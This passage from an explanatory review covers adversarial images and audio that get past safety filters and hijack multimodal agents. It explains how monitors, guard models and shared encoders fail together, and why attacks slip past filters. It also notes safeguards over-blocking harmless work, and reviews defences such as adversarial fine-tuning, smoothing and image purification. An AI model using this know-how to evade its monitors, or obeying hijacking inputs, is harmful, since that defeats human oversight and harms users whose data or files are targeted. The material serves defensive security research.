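Suppose w and both embeddings have length 1, the forbidden picture scores 0.9, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the embeddings are about 0.28 apart, so the disguised photo scores at least 0.62 and the filter blocks it. At a similarity of 0.90, they are about 0.45 apart, which guarantees only a score of at least 0.45, too low to ensure that the filter blocks the photo.

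Shi and colleagues also tested an older method that only matches a photo's embedding to that of a single unsafe target. At 16/255, the guards flagged 45% to 59% of these photos, compared with almost none of the unaltered ones. This supports the argument in part, since the guards often responded to the match even though the photos looked harmless. Some of the photos the guards passed may have been poor matches, which might not have conveyed the unsafe content to a model either. The researchers didn't test the photos on a model behind the guard, so we can't tell how many would have passed the filter and still conveyed the unsafe content to the model.

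A shared encoder doesn't help when the attacker disguises a forbidden picture as a harmless one, because the filter passes it and the model also treats it as harmless. That may be acceptable if the filter only has to control what the model responds to, but not if it also has to keep the picture away from people.

### How a shared encoder can still fail

The argument holds only if the filter and the model use the same numbers. They don't if the filter uses the encoder's pooled embedding and the model uses the patch lists. An attacker could then, in principle, bring the patch lists close to those of a forbidden item while keeping the pooled embedding closer to the dog's.

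A filter that reads the language model's internal activations has a similar problem. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the image comes before the text, and each position can draw only on earlier positions. Replacing the user's request did not change the activations at the image's positions at all, in any layer. A filter that reads only those positions can't distinguish a request to describe spoiled food from a request to serve it. The activations at the last position in the prompt depend on both the image and the request.

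Some evidence suggests that a filter could also classify the same image differently depending on which layer it reads. In an analysis they call preliminary, Azulay and colleagues replaced harmful objects in scenes with harmless ones and asked Qwen3-VL-8B to name the object in one word. Words for harmful things ranked high in some of the model's layers, and the word for the harmless object recovered its rank only in the final layer.

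The filter and the model may also process an image at different resolutions. Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, rescales an image into four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a single image of 336 by 336. Attacks on image downscaling exploit differences between the original file and the shrunken copy, and similar differences arise if software prepares the same file differently for the filter and the model.

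Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, show that such preparation can change a model's behaviour considerably. They gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as an image of the text. If I is the rate at which a model follows the image and T the rate at which it follows the text, their measure is

G = 100 · (I − T) / (I + T)

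Qwen2.5-VL followed images slightly more than text, with a G of 9.7. When the researchers prepared its images the way LLaVA does, without changing the model, G fell to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images the way Qwen2.5-VL does had little effect on LLaVA. The researchers didn't test filters or disguised photos, but their result is a good reason to give the filter exactly the pixels that the model receives.

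The argument doesn't cover attacks that match behaviour instead of embeddings, as AudioHijack does with sound, because the filter may have nothing familiar to detect. Xu and colleagues examined five jailbreak images of this kind using LLaVA's encoders. The images were almost always closer to a given harmful request than ordinary photos were, so they carried some trace of harmful content. But the similarities varied so much between requests that no single threshold separated the jailbreak images from the photos well.

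Finally, an attacker can directly target the processing that a filter does after the encoder. Chi and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful conversations, with full access to Llama Guard 3 Vision. The filter classified 21% of the harmful prompts as safe with the original images, and 70% after they altered the images by at most 8/255. They didn't check whether the altered images would still get a harmful answer from a model, which a real attack would also require.

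### Harmless files that match forbidden ones

Collisions can also make a filter block harmless files. The best-known case involves NeuralHash, a system that Apple announced in 2021 and later dropped. It was designed to find known images of child sexual abuse among the files users uploaded to iCloud. It used perceptual hashing, which gives each image a short code, or hash, that is supposed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. The system compared each hash with those of the known illegal images.

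Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and studied how it worked. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding z of 128 numbers. A fixed matrix B turns these into 96 numbers, y = B·z, and each bit of the hash records only whether the corresponding number is positive. An attacker therefore only has to match 96 signs, which is easier than matching the embedding.

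The researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos as a stand-in for the forbidden list. They then altered 10,000 other images, trying to give each one the closest hash on the list, and got an exact match for 90.8% of them. Many of the altered images had patches of colour, some conspicuous but most hard to notice. Someone could send such files to an innocent person, whose account the system might then flag. It was even easier to stop an image from matching its own hash. The researchers did this with almost invisible alterations to every image they tried, so forbidden pictures could also go undetected.

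Chi and colleagues considered a similar attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 and wrote that it "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi and colleagues disagree, describing a competitor who spreads altered photos online so that the filter blocks ordinary requests that include them. The attacker can also choose which category of violation the filter reports. When the researchers targeted "violent crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision applied that label in 80.6% of cases. Users who keep running into such errors may press the service to loosen its filter or turn it off.

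Blocking such a photo is an error if the filter and the model use different encoders, because the model would have treated the photo as harmless. If they share an encoder, the model might have responded to the unsafe content, so blocking the photo is the right decision, even though a user who uploaded a picture of a landscape would reasonably think it was a mistake.

### Harmful requests that a person could read

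Even without a collision, a model can also respond differently to the same request as text and as an image. The image-based symbol cipher of Azulay and colleagues worked much better on Claude Haiku 4.5 than its text equivalent. With a single attempt, the success rates were 15.1% for the image and 4.4% for the text. The cipher rates in the table below instead count a request as a success if any of five attempts worked. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to images.

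However, the gap varies. The table compares the cipher with riddles whose combined answers reveal the harmful request. It leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no result for text riddles.

| Model | Cipher, image | Cipher, text | Riddle, image | Riddle, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% | 52.2% | 67.9% |
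| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% | 29.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% | 38.4% | 62.3% |

Riddles worked better as text than as pictures on every model in the table. The researchers attribute this to the pictures being more ambiguous, since models misunderstood visual riddles more often. A low success rate can therefore reflect misunderstanding rather than safety.

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler change, moving a whole harmful instruction from the typed text into an image. They compared this with four other ways of presenting the same requests to three open models, across 13 kinds of harm. The image version got more harmful answers in 126 of the 156 comparisons. It raised the rate of harmful answers by 7 percentage points on average, and by 11.6 points compared with plain text alone. In the Cisco tests, by contrast, GPT-4o complied less often with requests in images than with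 typed ones, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

These images get through because the filter doesn't process them, or because the model's safety training doesn't cover requests in that form. None of them are embedding collisions, since a person or a capable enough filter could work out the request.

### Filtering the answer

A filter can also check the model's answer, which avoids some of these problems because a harmful written answer is ordinary text no matter how the attacker disguised the request. Azulay and colleagues found that a small text filter flagged most of the harmful answers that their symbol cipher produced, and rarely flagged refusals.

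Chi and colleagues also got better results on answers than on prompts. In Meta's tests without an attack, Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 91.6% of harmful answers, compared with 62.3% of harmful prompts. Altering the image by up to 8/255 raised the share of harmful answers that the filter passed from 6% to 22%, and removing the limit raised it only to 27%. The attack probably had some effect because the filter still receives the image when it judges an answer. A filter that reads only the answer couldn't be attacked through the image, but it would miss answers that are harmful only in combination with the picture.

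A filter on a model's answers can catch only what is recognisably harmful in those answers. If a model describes a disguised tank as an ambulance, the description contains nothing for the filter to block.

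## How should agents that read images, audio and files be monitored?

Suppose an agent sorts photos from a roadside camera, and an attacker has altered a photo of a tank so that the agent mistakes it for an ambulance. The agent writes "ambulance, no action needed" in its log. No check that uses only this entry can detect the error, because a real photo of an ambulance with the same embedding would have produced the same entry, apart from any randomness in the choice of words. Asking the agent to look at the photo again only produces another description from the same embedding.

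### What to record

An investigator needs the file exactly as it arrived. A web address isn't enough, because the picture there may change. A copy saved as a JPEG may not be enough either, because JPEG compression slightly changes pixel values, and the attack itself may change them by only a few brightness levels.

The log should also include the exact input the model received after resizing and conversion. For a PDF, this is the extracted text or the page images. For a computer-use agent, it is the screenshot after the screen parser has drawn boxes on it and another step has shrunk it. Comparing this input with the original file exposes display mismatches, such as words that appear only in the shrunken version. If the two show the same thing and the agent still described it wrongly, the error arose inside the model.

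Storing the input takes less space than storing the embedding. A 336-by-336-pixel image takes 338,688 bytes uncompressed, while the 589,824 numbers that LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces from it take about 1.2 million bytes at 16 bits each. An investigator who has the input and the same version of the encoder can recalculate the embedding. The log should therefore include the versions of the model and of the software that prepared the file.

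Recording where each file came from helps to find other agents compromised by the same attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes to compromise every agent that summarises it. Once someone identifies one bad file, the operator can search the logs for the same sender or for identical copies. An attacker can defeat the search for copies by making each one slightly different.

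Finally, the log should connect each input to the actions that followed. In the AgentHijack experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the screenshots, the model's outputs, the parsed actions, the running logs and the results of checks on the computer's final state. These records showed the stage at which each attack succeeded or failed. An operator who kept only the final state would miss an attack that failed because the wrong window was active, although the same attack might work the next day.

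Replaying a suspicious input can then test whether it caused the behaviour, but one normal response doesn't show that the file is safe. At a temperature of 1, even the malicious patches built for many screens worked only 75% to 90% of the time on new screens.

An uncompressed screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 million bytes, so storing one for each step of a 50-step task takes about 311 million. Lossless compression reduces this without changing any pixels. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, because screenshots contain messages, bank balances and whatever else was open at the time. The operator has to restrict access to the log and eventually delete old records, including some that may hold evidence of attacks nobody has noticed yet.

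### Reading the inputs, the text or the actions

A monitor that reads the same inputs as the agent can look for written instructions in a picture or a second voice in a recording, and can compare a photo with the agent's description. Suppose a photo of a tank has been altered so that the agent identifies it as an ambulance. A monitor with a different encoder will probably detect the tank if the alteration doesn't transfer, but one with the same encoder is likely to make the same mistake as the agent. When an agent checks its own work, the agent and the monitor are the same model, and voice models that did this caught only 28% of AudioHijack attacks.

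Such a monitor is also exposed to the attack. The patches that Aichberger and colleagues built made a model write a malicious program across many user tasks. A monitor based on the same model might write that program instead of a verdict, although the researchers didn't test this. The software that collects the verdicts should treat anything other than a clear answer as an alarm.

A monitor that reads only derived text is cheaper to run and has one real advantage over a person. It can read the text that software extracted from a PDF, including words that don't appear on the page. But it loses everything that the conversion to text leaves out. Aichberger and colleagues required their patches to satisfy

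g(s + δ) = g(s)

where g is the screen parser, s the screenshot and δ the change to its pixels. The parser had to produce the same boxes and descriptions with and without the attack, because a change in them could have weakened it. In practice, the researchers regularly checked that the parser hadn't drawn a box on the patch, and it never did. A monitor that read only the parser's descriptions, which covered 18 elements on the desktop and 62 on the social media page, would have had nothing to find.

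Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next actions. The altered image never reaches it, so the encoder doesn't matter. If the user asked for information about the computer and the agent is about to delete a folder of course notes, the verifier can object without knowing why. It has to judge the specific command rather than flag all terminal use, because all the harmless tasks in AgentHijack also required a terminal. It also shouldn't see the agent's explanation of the action, which the image may have influenced. The verifier is still partly exposed to the attacker, since an action such as sending an email can contain text that the attacker chose.

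An action can also fit the request and still be wrong. Suppose a user says "pay the attached invoice", and an altered image makes the agent misread the account number. The payment fits the request, so a verifier that hasn't processed the invoice can't detect that the money is going to the wrong account. The same verifier would approve the false entry about the ambulance.

Checking effects as well as actions helps when a command hides what it does, for example by starting a program with an innocent name. AgentHijack could check for each attack goal directly, but in ordinary use the goal isn't known in advance, so a monitor would have to list every changed file and stopped service and compare the list with the task. Checking effects also finds harm only after it has happened, when a backup can restore a deleted folder but a private key that has left the computer can't be taken back.

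The table shows what each kind of monitor would probably do. These are deductions from how the attacks work, not measured detection rates.

| Attack | Reads the inputs | Reads derived text | Judges actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised photo gets a false description | Catches it only if its own encoder isn't fooled | Misses it | Misses it unless an odd action follows |
| Legible instruction in a picture | Usually catches it | Catches it if text extraction works | Catches it if the action doesn't fit the request |
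| Invisible instruction in a PDF | Catches it if it also gets the extracted text | Usually catches it | Catches it if the action doesn't fit the request |
| Patch that triggers a command | Uncertain, and the patch may hijack it | Misses it | Catches it if the command doesn't fit the request |
| Altered recording that triggers an email | Uncertain | Probably misses it | Catches it if the email doesn't fit the request |
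| Altered account number on an invoice | Catches it only if its own encoder isn't fooled | Catches it only if text extraction isn't fooled | Misses it |

### When two checks fail together

The obvious response is to use more than one monitor. How much a second one adds depends on which attacks it misses:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two hypothetical checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks the first missed, so 1% of all attacks pass both. If the second instead misses 80% of the attacks the first missed, 8% pass both. The table adds a much weaker check for comparison.

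| Second check | Share of all attacks it misses | Share it misses of those the first missed | Attacks that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
| Good and independent | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Good, with shared failures | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Weak but independent | 50% | 50% | 50 |

When a system already has one check, adding a second that catches half of all attacks and fails independently of the first helps more than adding one that catches 90% but tends to miss the same attacks as the first. An independent check that caught 20% of attacks would help as much as the 90% check.

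Testing each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem. In both rows with a good second check, that check misses 100 of 1,000 attacks. With shared failures, 80 of those 100 also got past the first check. An operator can discover this only by running both checks on the same attacks and counting the ones that pass both. Even that count assumes a fixed mix of attacks, and an attacker who learned which 80 got through would send more like them.

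A shared encoder is the clearest reason to expect a monitor and an agent to fail on the same inputs. LLaVA uses CLIP's encoder, the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL share a vision encoder, and the two Voxtral voice models share an audio encoder. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision from the Llama 3.2 vision model, which Aichberger and colleagues hijacked. If an operator used Llama Guard 3 Vision to monitor an agent based on Llama 3.2, both might encode each image in much the same way. Commercial developers seldom say which encoder they use, so a customer can't easily tell whether a monitor from another company uses a different one.

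Giving the monitor a different encoder from the agent's helps against some attacks much more than others. Photos altered to trigger one guard model fooled three guards with other encoders at most 3.7% of the time. But M-Attack-V2 images, which were designed to transfer between models, made GPT-6 Astra describe the target picture in 60 of 100 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97. If both models received the same images, at least 57 of the 100 must have fooled both. Independent failures would give about 58, so these figures aren't evidence that the two models tend to fail together. But because both were easy to fool, a monitor from a different developer would often have confirmed the agent's mistake.

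### Injection results from a developer

Anthropic uses two layers of checks in some of its agents. Prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. A separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode and writes that an attack "would have to defeat both independently to succeed".

The table shows attack success rates from the Fable 5.1 system card, first without these safeguards and then with them. The safeguards are only the probes in the first three rows and both layers in the last. All the models used extended thinking. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios made 200 attempts at each scenario.

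| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.68% → 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 90.93% → 18.21% |
| Computer use | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 0.18% → 0.18% |
| Browser | 2.64% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% | 2.09% → 0% |

In coding, the probes stopped between 61% and 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In computer use, where the agent works from screenshots, they made little difference to these three models. This is weak evidence that the probes handle text better than images. Fable 5.1's 0.07% is only two successes in 2,800 attempts, and the probes did help Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, cutting the attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%.

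The browser result is the best evidence for combining the two layers. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios, some of which presented the attack in a screenshot. By a common rule of thumb, zero successes in n independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, or 0.27% here. Attempts within one scenario probably resemble each other, so it is safer to count scenarios, which raises the limit to 2.7%. The attacks were also first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody tuned them to get past auto mode. Because Anthropic switched on both layers at once, the result doesn't show how often the classifier caught what the probes had missed, which is the number required for the shared-failure calculation.

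An attack success rate of zero may not last. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that newer attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios when the safeguards were off.

Outside testing also suggests that agents are most vulnerable when they work from screens. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, without Anthropic's special protection against injection. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and no cases with other tools, for an overall rate of 1.0%. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%, though the models didn't all have the same safeguards.

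One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier against cyber misuse that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, the older model answered 95% of the requests. Every successful attack was against it, and none was among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier determined which requests were passed on and may have left the easier ones to Fable 5.1. Still, an operator should test the whole system as users will encounter it, including whatever takes over when a safeguard intervenes.

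None of this measures embedding collisions. Anthropic describes prompt injection as hidden instructions in content, and its account of the tests doesn't mention images with faintly altered pixels. The low rates show that Claude models have become good at ignoring instructions they can read, but not how they would respond to an image whose embedding has been moved.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

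An operator can also assume that some attacks will get past every monitor, and limit the damage they can do. OpenAI recommends this in March 2026 guidance, according to the security vendor Penligent. Unlike monitors that read images, limits on an agent's permissions work even when the altered file goes undetected.

Anthropic notes that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. One remedy is to divide the work between two models. The first reads the untrusted file but has no tools and no access to private data. The second has the tools but sees only a short, fixed-form answer from the first model. If the first model has to choose from a list of 200 dog breeds, its answer carries at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The shorter of the two malicious programs in the experiments by Aichberger and colleagues was 33 tokens long, or about 560 bits at 17 bits per token.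 An altered photo could still make the first model choose the wrong breed, but the answer couldn't carry either program. The designer has to be careful about what the answer controls, since a single "yes" can do harm if it approves a payment.

Restricting where data can go protects secrets even when one model does everything. Software marks the session as soon as the agent reads outside material, and the agent then can't send private data to any address the user hasn't named. This would have blocked the attack in which altered recordings made voice models email a user's calendar to an attacker. The mark has to stay for the rest of the session, because the image or recording remains in the agent's history and can keep influencing it. Files that the agent writes afterwards need the mark too. The rule doesn't stop the agent from deleting a folder or writing a false summary, so deletion needs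 its own restriction.

Asking for confirmation gives the user a chance to stop an action, and AudioHijack's calendar attack worked least often on the model that often asked first. The confirmation message should show the actual recipient and file names, and it should come from ordinary software because an altered image may also influence a message the agent writes. Confirmation helps with the altered invoice only if the user compares the account number with a trusted source.

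### What the limits cost

Frequent confirmation requests soon lose their value. An agent that asks 20 times a day makes 5,000 requests in a year of 250 working days. Answering them at ten seconds each takes about 14 hours, and if only one is an attack, the user has little reason to read that one carefully. Asking only before payments, deletions and messages to new recipients reduces the number of requests, but an attack made up of smaller steps can then happen without triggering one.

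Monitors also interrupt harmless work. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps and these errors are independent, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one needless interruption. With two such monitors, either of which can stop the agent, the chance rises to 63%. Anthropic's injection results don't include a false alarm rate for the probes or the action classifier, so they show the benefit of the two layers but not how often they interrupt harmless work.

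Safeguards against hacking address a different danger, but they give some idea of how much overblocking can reduce an agent's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking. In Gray Swan's tests, the safeguards passed roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older model. Permission rules work differently and may reduce performance more or less than this.

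Marking outside material is especially limiting for computer-use agents. The whole screen reaches the model as one picture, so a single advertisement or stranger's post is enough to mark the session, often at the first screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues advise users to avoid these agents for now or to run them only on virtual machines without sensitive data. This is sensible for someone who wants a summary of public posts, but it rules out most uses of an assistant with access to a person's own files.

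The effect of restricting an agent's abilities therefore depends heavily on its job. An agent that sorts photos doesn't need an email account, so it can do the same work without one. An agent that answers a user's email has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private messages and send replies, so any rule that keeps those abilities apart also stops it from doing part of its job.

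## Can collisions be prevented or detected?

Limiting an agent's abilities reduces the harm a collision can do, but the altered photo still has the wrong embedding. A developer can try to train the encoder to respond less to faint changes, clean each file before encoding it, or look for signs of an attack in the model's internal states. Each approach has stopped attacks in experiments, but the results are less clear when attackers design their images to evade the defence.

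### Training the encoder to ignore faint changes

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the encoder while training it. For each training image, software searches within a perturbation budget for the change that disturbs the encoder's output most, then adjusts the encoder so that the change has less effect. Doing this while training CLIP from scratch takes a great deal of computing. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), training the finished encoder a little further in this way takes less.

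TeCoA, the first method of this kind for CLIP, used labelled ImageNet photos to train the encoder to keep an altered photo's embedding closest to the text for the correct class. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with it. Training considers only ImageNet's class names, so embeddings can shift relative to all other text. The training also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. The encoder could therefore double an embedding's length without penalty, but LLaVA's projection layer has learned to work with the original lengths.

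Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. If f₀ is the original CLIP encoder and f the new one, training minimises

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

Here x′ is any version of the photo x within the budget, and the new encoder should give every such version roughly the embedding that the old encoder gave x. In the toy encoder from earlier, A′ was within 0.1 of A but had B's embedding. After this training, A′ should have an embedding close to A's and no longer collide with B. Unaltered photos also keep nearly the same embeddings, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP.

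Suppose the training worked so well that, for every image, no change within the budget left the embedding more than η away from the original encoder's. If an altered dog photo x′ then had the same embedding as a forbidden picture x*, the triangle inequality would give

‖f₀(x) − f₀(x*)‖ ≤ ‖f₀(x) − f(x′)‖ + ‖f(x*) − f₀(x*)‖ ≤ 2η

An attacker could therefore not make two pictures collide if their original embeddings were more than 2η apart.

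In practice, the protection is partial. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages aren't percentages. The attacks used full access to the model, so the results cover an attacker who knows about the new encoder.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
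|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA lost about 15% of its score on unaltered images. The score fell most on questions about text in images, from 37.1 to 27.6, and less on general questions, from 74.5 to 68.3.

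These attacks only had to make the answers worse, which is easier than producing a collision with a chosen picture. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA write a chosen sentence. With the original encoder, an altered photo of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a link. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA described the street. Encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted these targeted attacks, but those trained at 2/255 did not.

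The researchers conclude that a third party can no longer mislead users with such "stealth" images once a developer installs the new encoder. This conclusion is too strong, because they tested only changes of at most 4/255, and people often miss the larger changes that M-Attack-V2 makes.

Later methods try to reduce the loss in ordinary performance. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes part of this loss to training on a classification dataset, and follows CLIP's original training more closely. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) compares the altered image's embedding with the embeddings of whole captions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends adversarial training to CLIP's text encoder. But it hardens the two encoders separately and doesn't test an attacker who alters an image and a text together.

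Robustness may also reduce performance more than standard tests suggest. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary and robust versions of CLIP on images with difficult natural variation but no tampering. The robust version did worse in most cases.

### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee for a new photo, since the search during training can miss the worst change. Certified smoothing does give one. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, with p above one half, the result can't change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

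R = σ · z(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is the bell-curve conversion used earlier for d′. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The guarantee holds against every attack within that length, including attacks not yet invented and attacks by people who know exactly how the defence works. But R is small compared with the total length of a change spread over a whole image. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, R is 0.58. Changing each of 150,528 pixel values by ε gives a total length of ε·√150,528, or about 388ε. The guarantee therefore covers a change of less than 0.4 brightness levels to every pixel value. It covers a change of 4 brightness levels (4/255) only if the attacker alters no more than about 1,400 values, less than 1% of the total.

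Covering a change of 4/255 everywhere would require an R of 6.1. Even if σ were 1, as large as the whole range from black to full brightness, p would have to exceed 99.9999999%.

Smoothing is also slow, because the encoder has to process many noisy copies to estimate p. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99% takes about 690 copies that all get the same answer.

A vision-language model writes free text, so there may be no fixed list of answers to vote on. A developer could average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead. If each embedding has length 1, the average moves by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of change to the image, or 3.2 when σ is 0.25. For a change of 4/255 across the image, the limit is about 19. Two such averages can never be more than 2 apart, so this limit does not rule out any collisions.

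### Changes that a model shouldn't ignore

A guarantee that a classifier's answer won't change helps only if the answer should stay the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within limits that would not alter some classifiers' answers. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

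Forty people classified ordinary digits, 100 digits altered automatically and 50 altered by hand, with the alterations limited to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand.

One classifier was proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the handmade digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct that the classifier's answers would stay the same, but it was a mistake to assume that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another.

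Classifiers without a certificate had the same problem. On digits that people read differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, while the labels from a network trained to resist changes of that size never matched.

In the general argument, ε* is the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different meaning for people. A model trained to ignore changes only up to ε* can still be fooled by a larger change that preserves the meaning, but one trained to ignore changes larger than ε* has to ignore at least one that alters it. A distance measure that always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

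Adversarial training can therefore replace one kind of collision with another. It may stop faint noise from giving a dog photo the embedding of a tank, but it may also make it harder for the model to tell apart two photos that differ in a small, meaningful detail.

How much this matters for photos depends on the budget. A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness levels out of 255, while FARE's budget of 4/255 will seldom alter what a photo shows. But digit classifiers became more vulnerable to meaningful changes even when the researchers trained them with budgets below 0.1 (about 25/255). Tramèr and colleagues also cite a finding that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Training an encoder to resist M-Attack-V2 at its full budget would teach it to ignore some changes that people can see. FARE's poorer results on text in images might be a mild form of this problem, although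 the experiment didn't test for it.

These results concern small changes and final classifications, not embeddings. Adversarial training seems to help with embeddings of unrelated pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that, in robust models, it is hard to find two images with different meanings and nearly the same internal representation. Consistent with this, people recognised Feather and colleagues' metamers more easily when they came from adversarially trained networks. The trade-off may be worthwhile for a model that sorts holiday photos, but less so for one that reads digits on invoices.

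### Cleaning the image before encoding it

A developer who can't retrain the encoder can alter each image before encoding it. A collision depends on precise pixel values, so JPEG compression, blurring or added noise may break the match. A more elaborate method passes the image through a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses it into fewer numbers and generates a new image from them. The new image tends to lose faint patterns that ordinary photos don't contain.

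*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that redraws each image ten times with a VAE, adding different random noise inside the VAE each time, and takes a majority vote over the results. The test photos came from the *Adversarial Illusions* study and had been altered to match unrelated texts in ImageBind. An image generator made a new picture from each photo's embedding, and a classifier labelled the picture. The table shows how often that label was the attacker's target and how often it was the photo's correct class.

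| Treatment | Altered photo: attacker's target | Altered photo: correct class | Unaltered photo: correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Blurring | 0% | 26% | 29% |
| Random geometric distortion | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Horizontal flip | 0% | 17% | 45% |
| VAE, one redrawing | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, vote over ten | 0% | 43% | 46% |

The vote cut the attack success rate from 62% to zero, but so did every other treatment in the table, even flipping the photo left to right. The altered photos were evidently fragile. The treatments differed mainly in how well they recovered the original content. The vote did best, recovering the correct class about as often as the undefended system did with unaltered photos.

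Part of that advantage probably comes from voting. A single redrawing did worse than a single geometric distortion, and the researchers don't report results for a vote over ten distorted copies. Voting could also explain why the defence slightly improved the results on unaltered photos.

Redrawing took 0.3 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for the encoder, generator and classifier. This comparison seems to leave out the time added by the vote, which requires the rest of the system to process ten images instead of one. A vote also suits class labels better than written answers. When Akbarian and colleagues tested text descriptions, they generated one per image, and drawing more versions made little difference.

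The test photos showed familiar objects, which are still recognisable after losing some detail. Lost detail may matter more in an invoice, because a VAE that redraws small print could change a digit in the account number even without an attacker.

The main test used photos altered by an attacker who did not account for the defence. In a further test, the attacker had the VAE and tried to alter each image so that its redrawn version matched the target. Attacks generally reached a cosine similarity of 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps without the VAE, but none reached it in 3,000 steps with the VAE, and most stayed below 0.19.

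This is encouraging, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists. The researchers think the search failed partly because the VAE disrupts the calculation of how each pixel affects the result. Attackers can sometimes get around this, as Rando and colleagues did by training a smooth substitute for Chameleon's rounding step. Akbarian and colleagues note that MagNet, an earlier defence that detected and cleaned altered images, remained vulnerable to attackers who knew how it worked. Elsewhere, they describe their setting as one where the attacker can't optimise through the purifier, so the further test is best treated as a first check.

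Cleaning also has little effect on images whose harmful content lies in broad shapes, such as the textured scenes that Zhao, Ji and colleagues worked instructions into.

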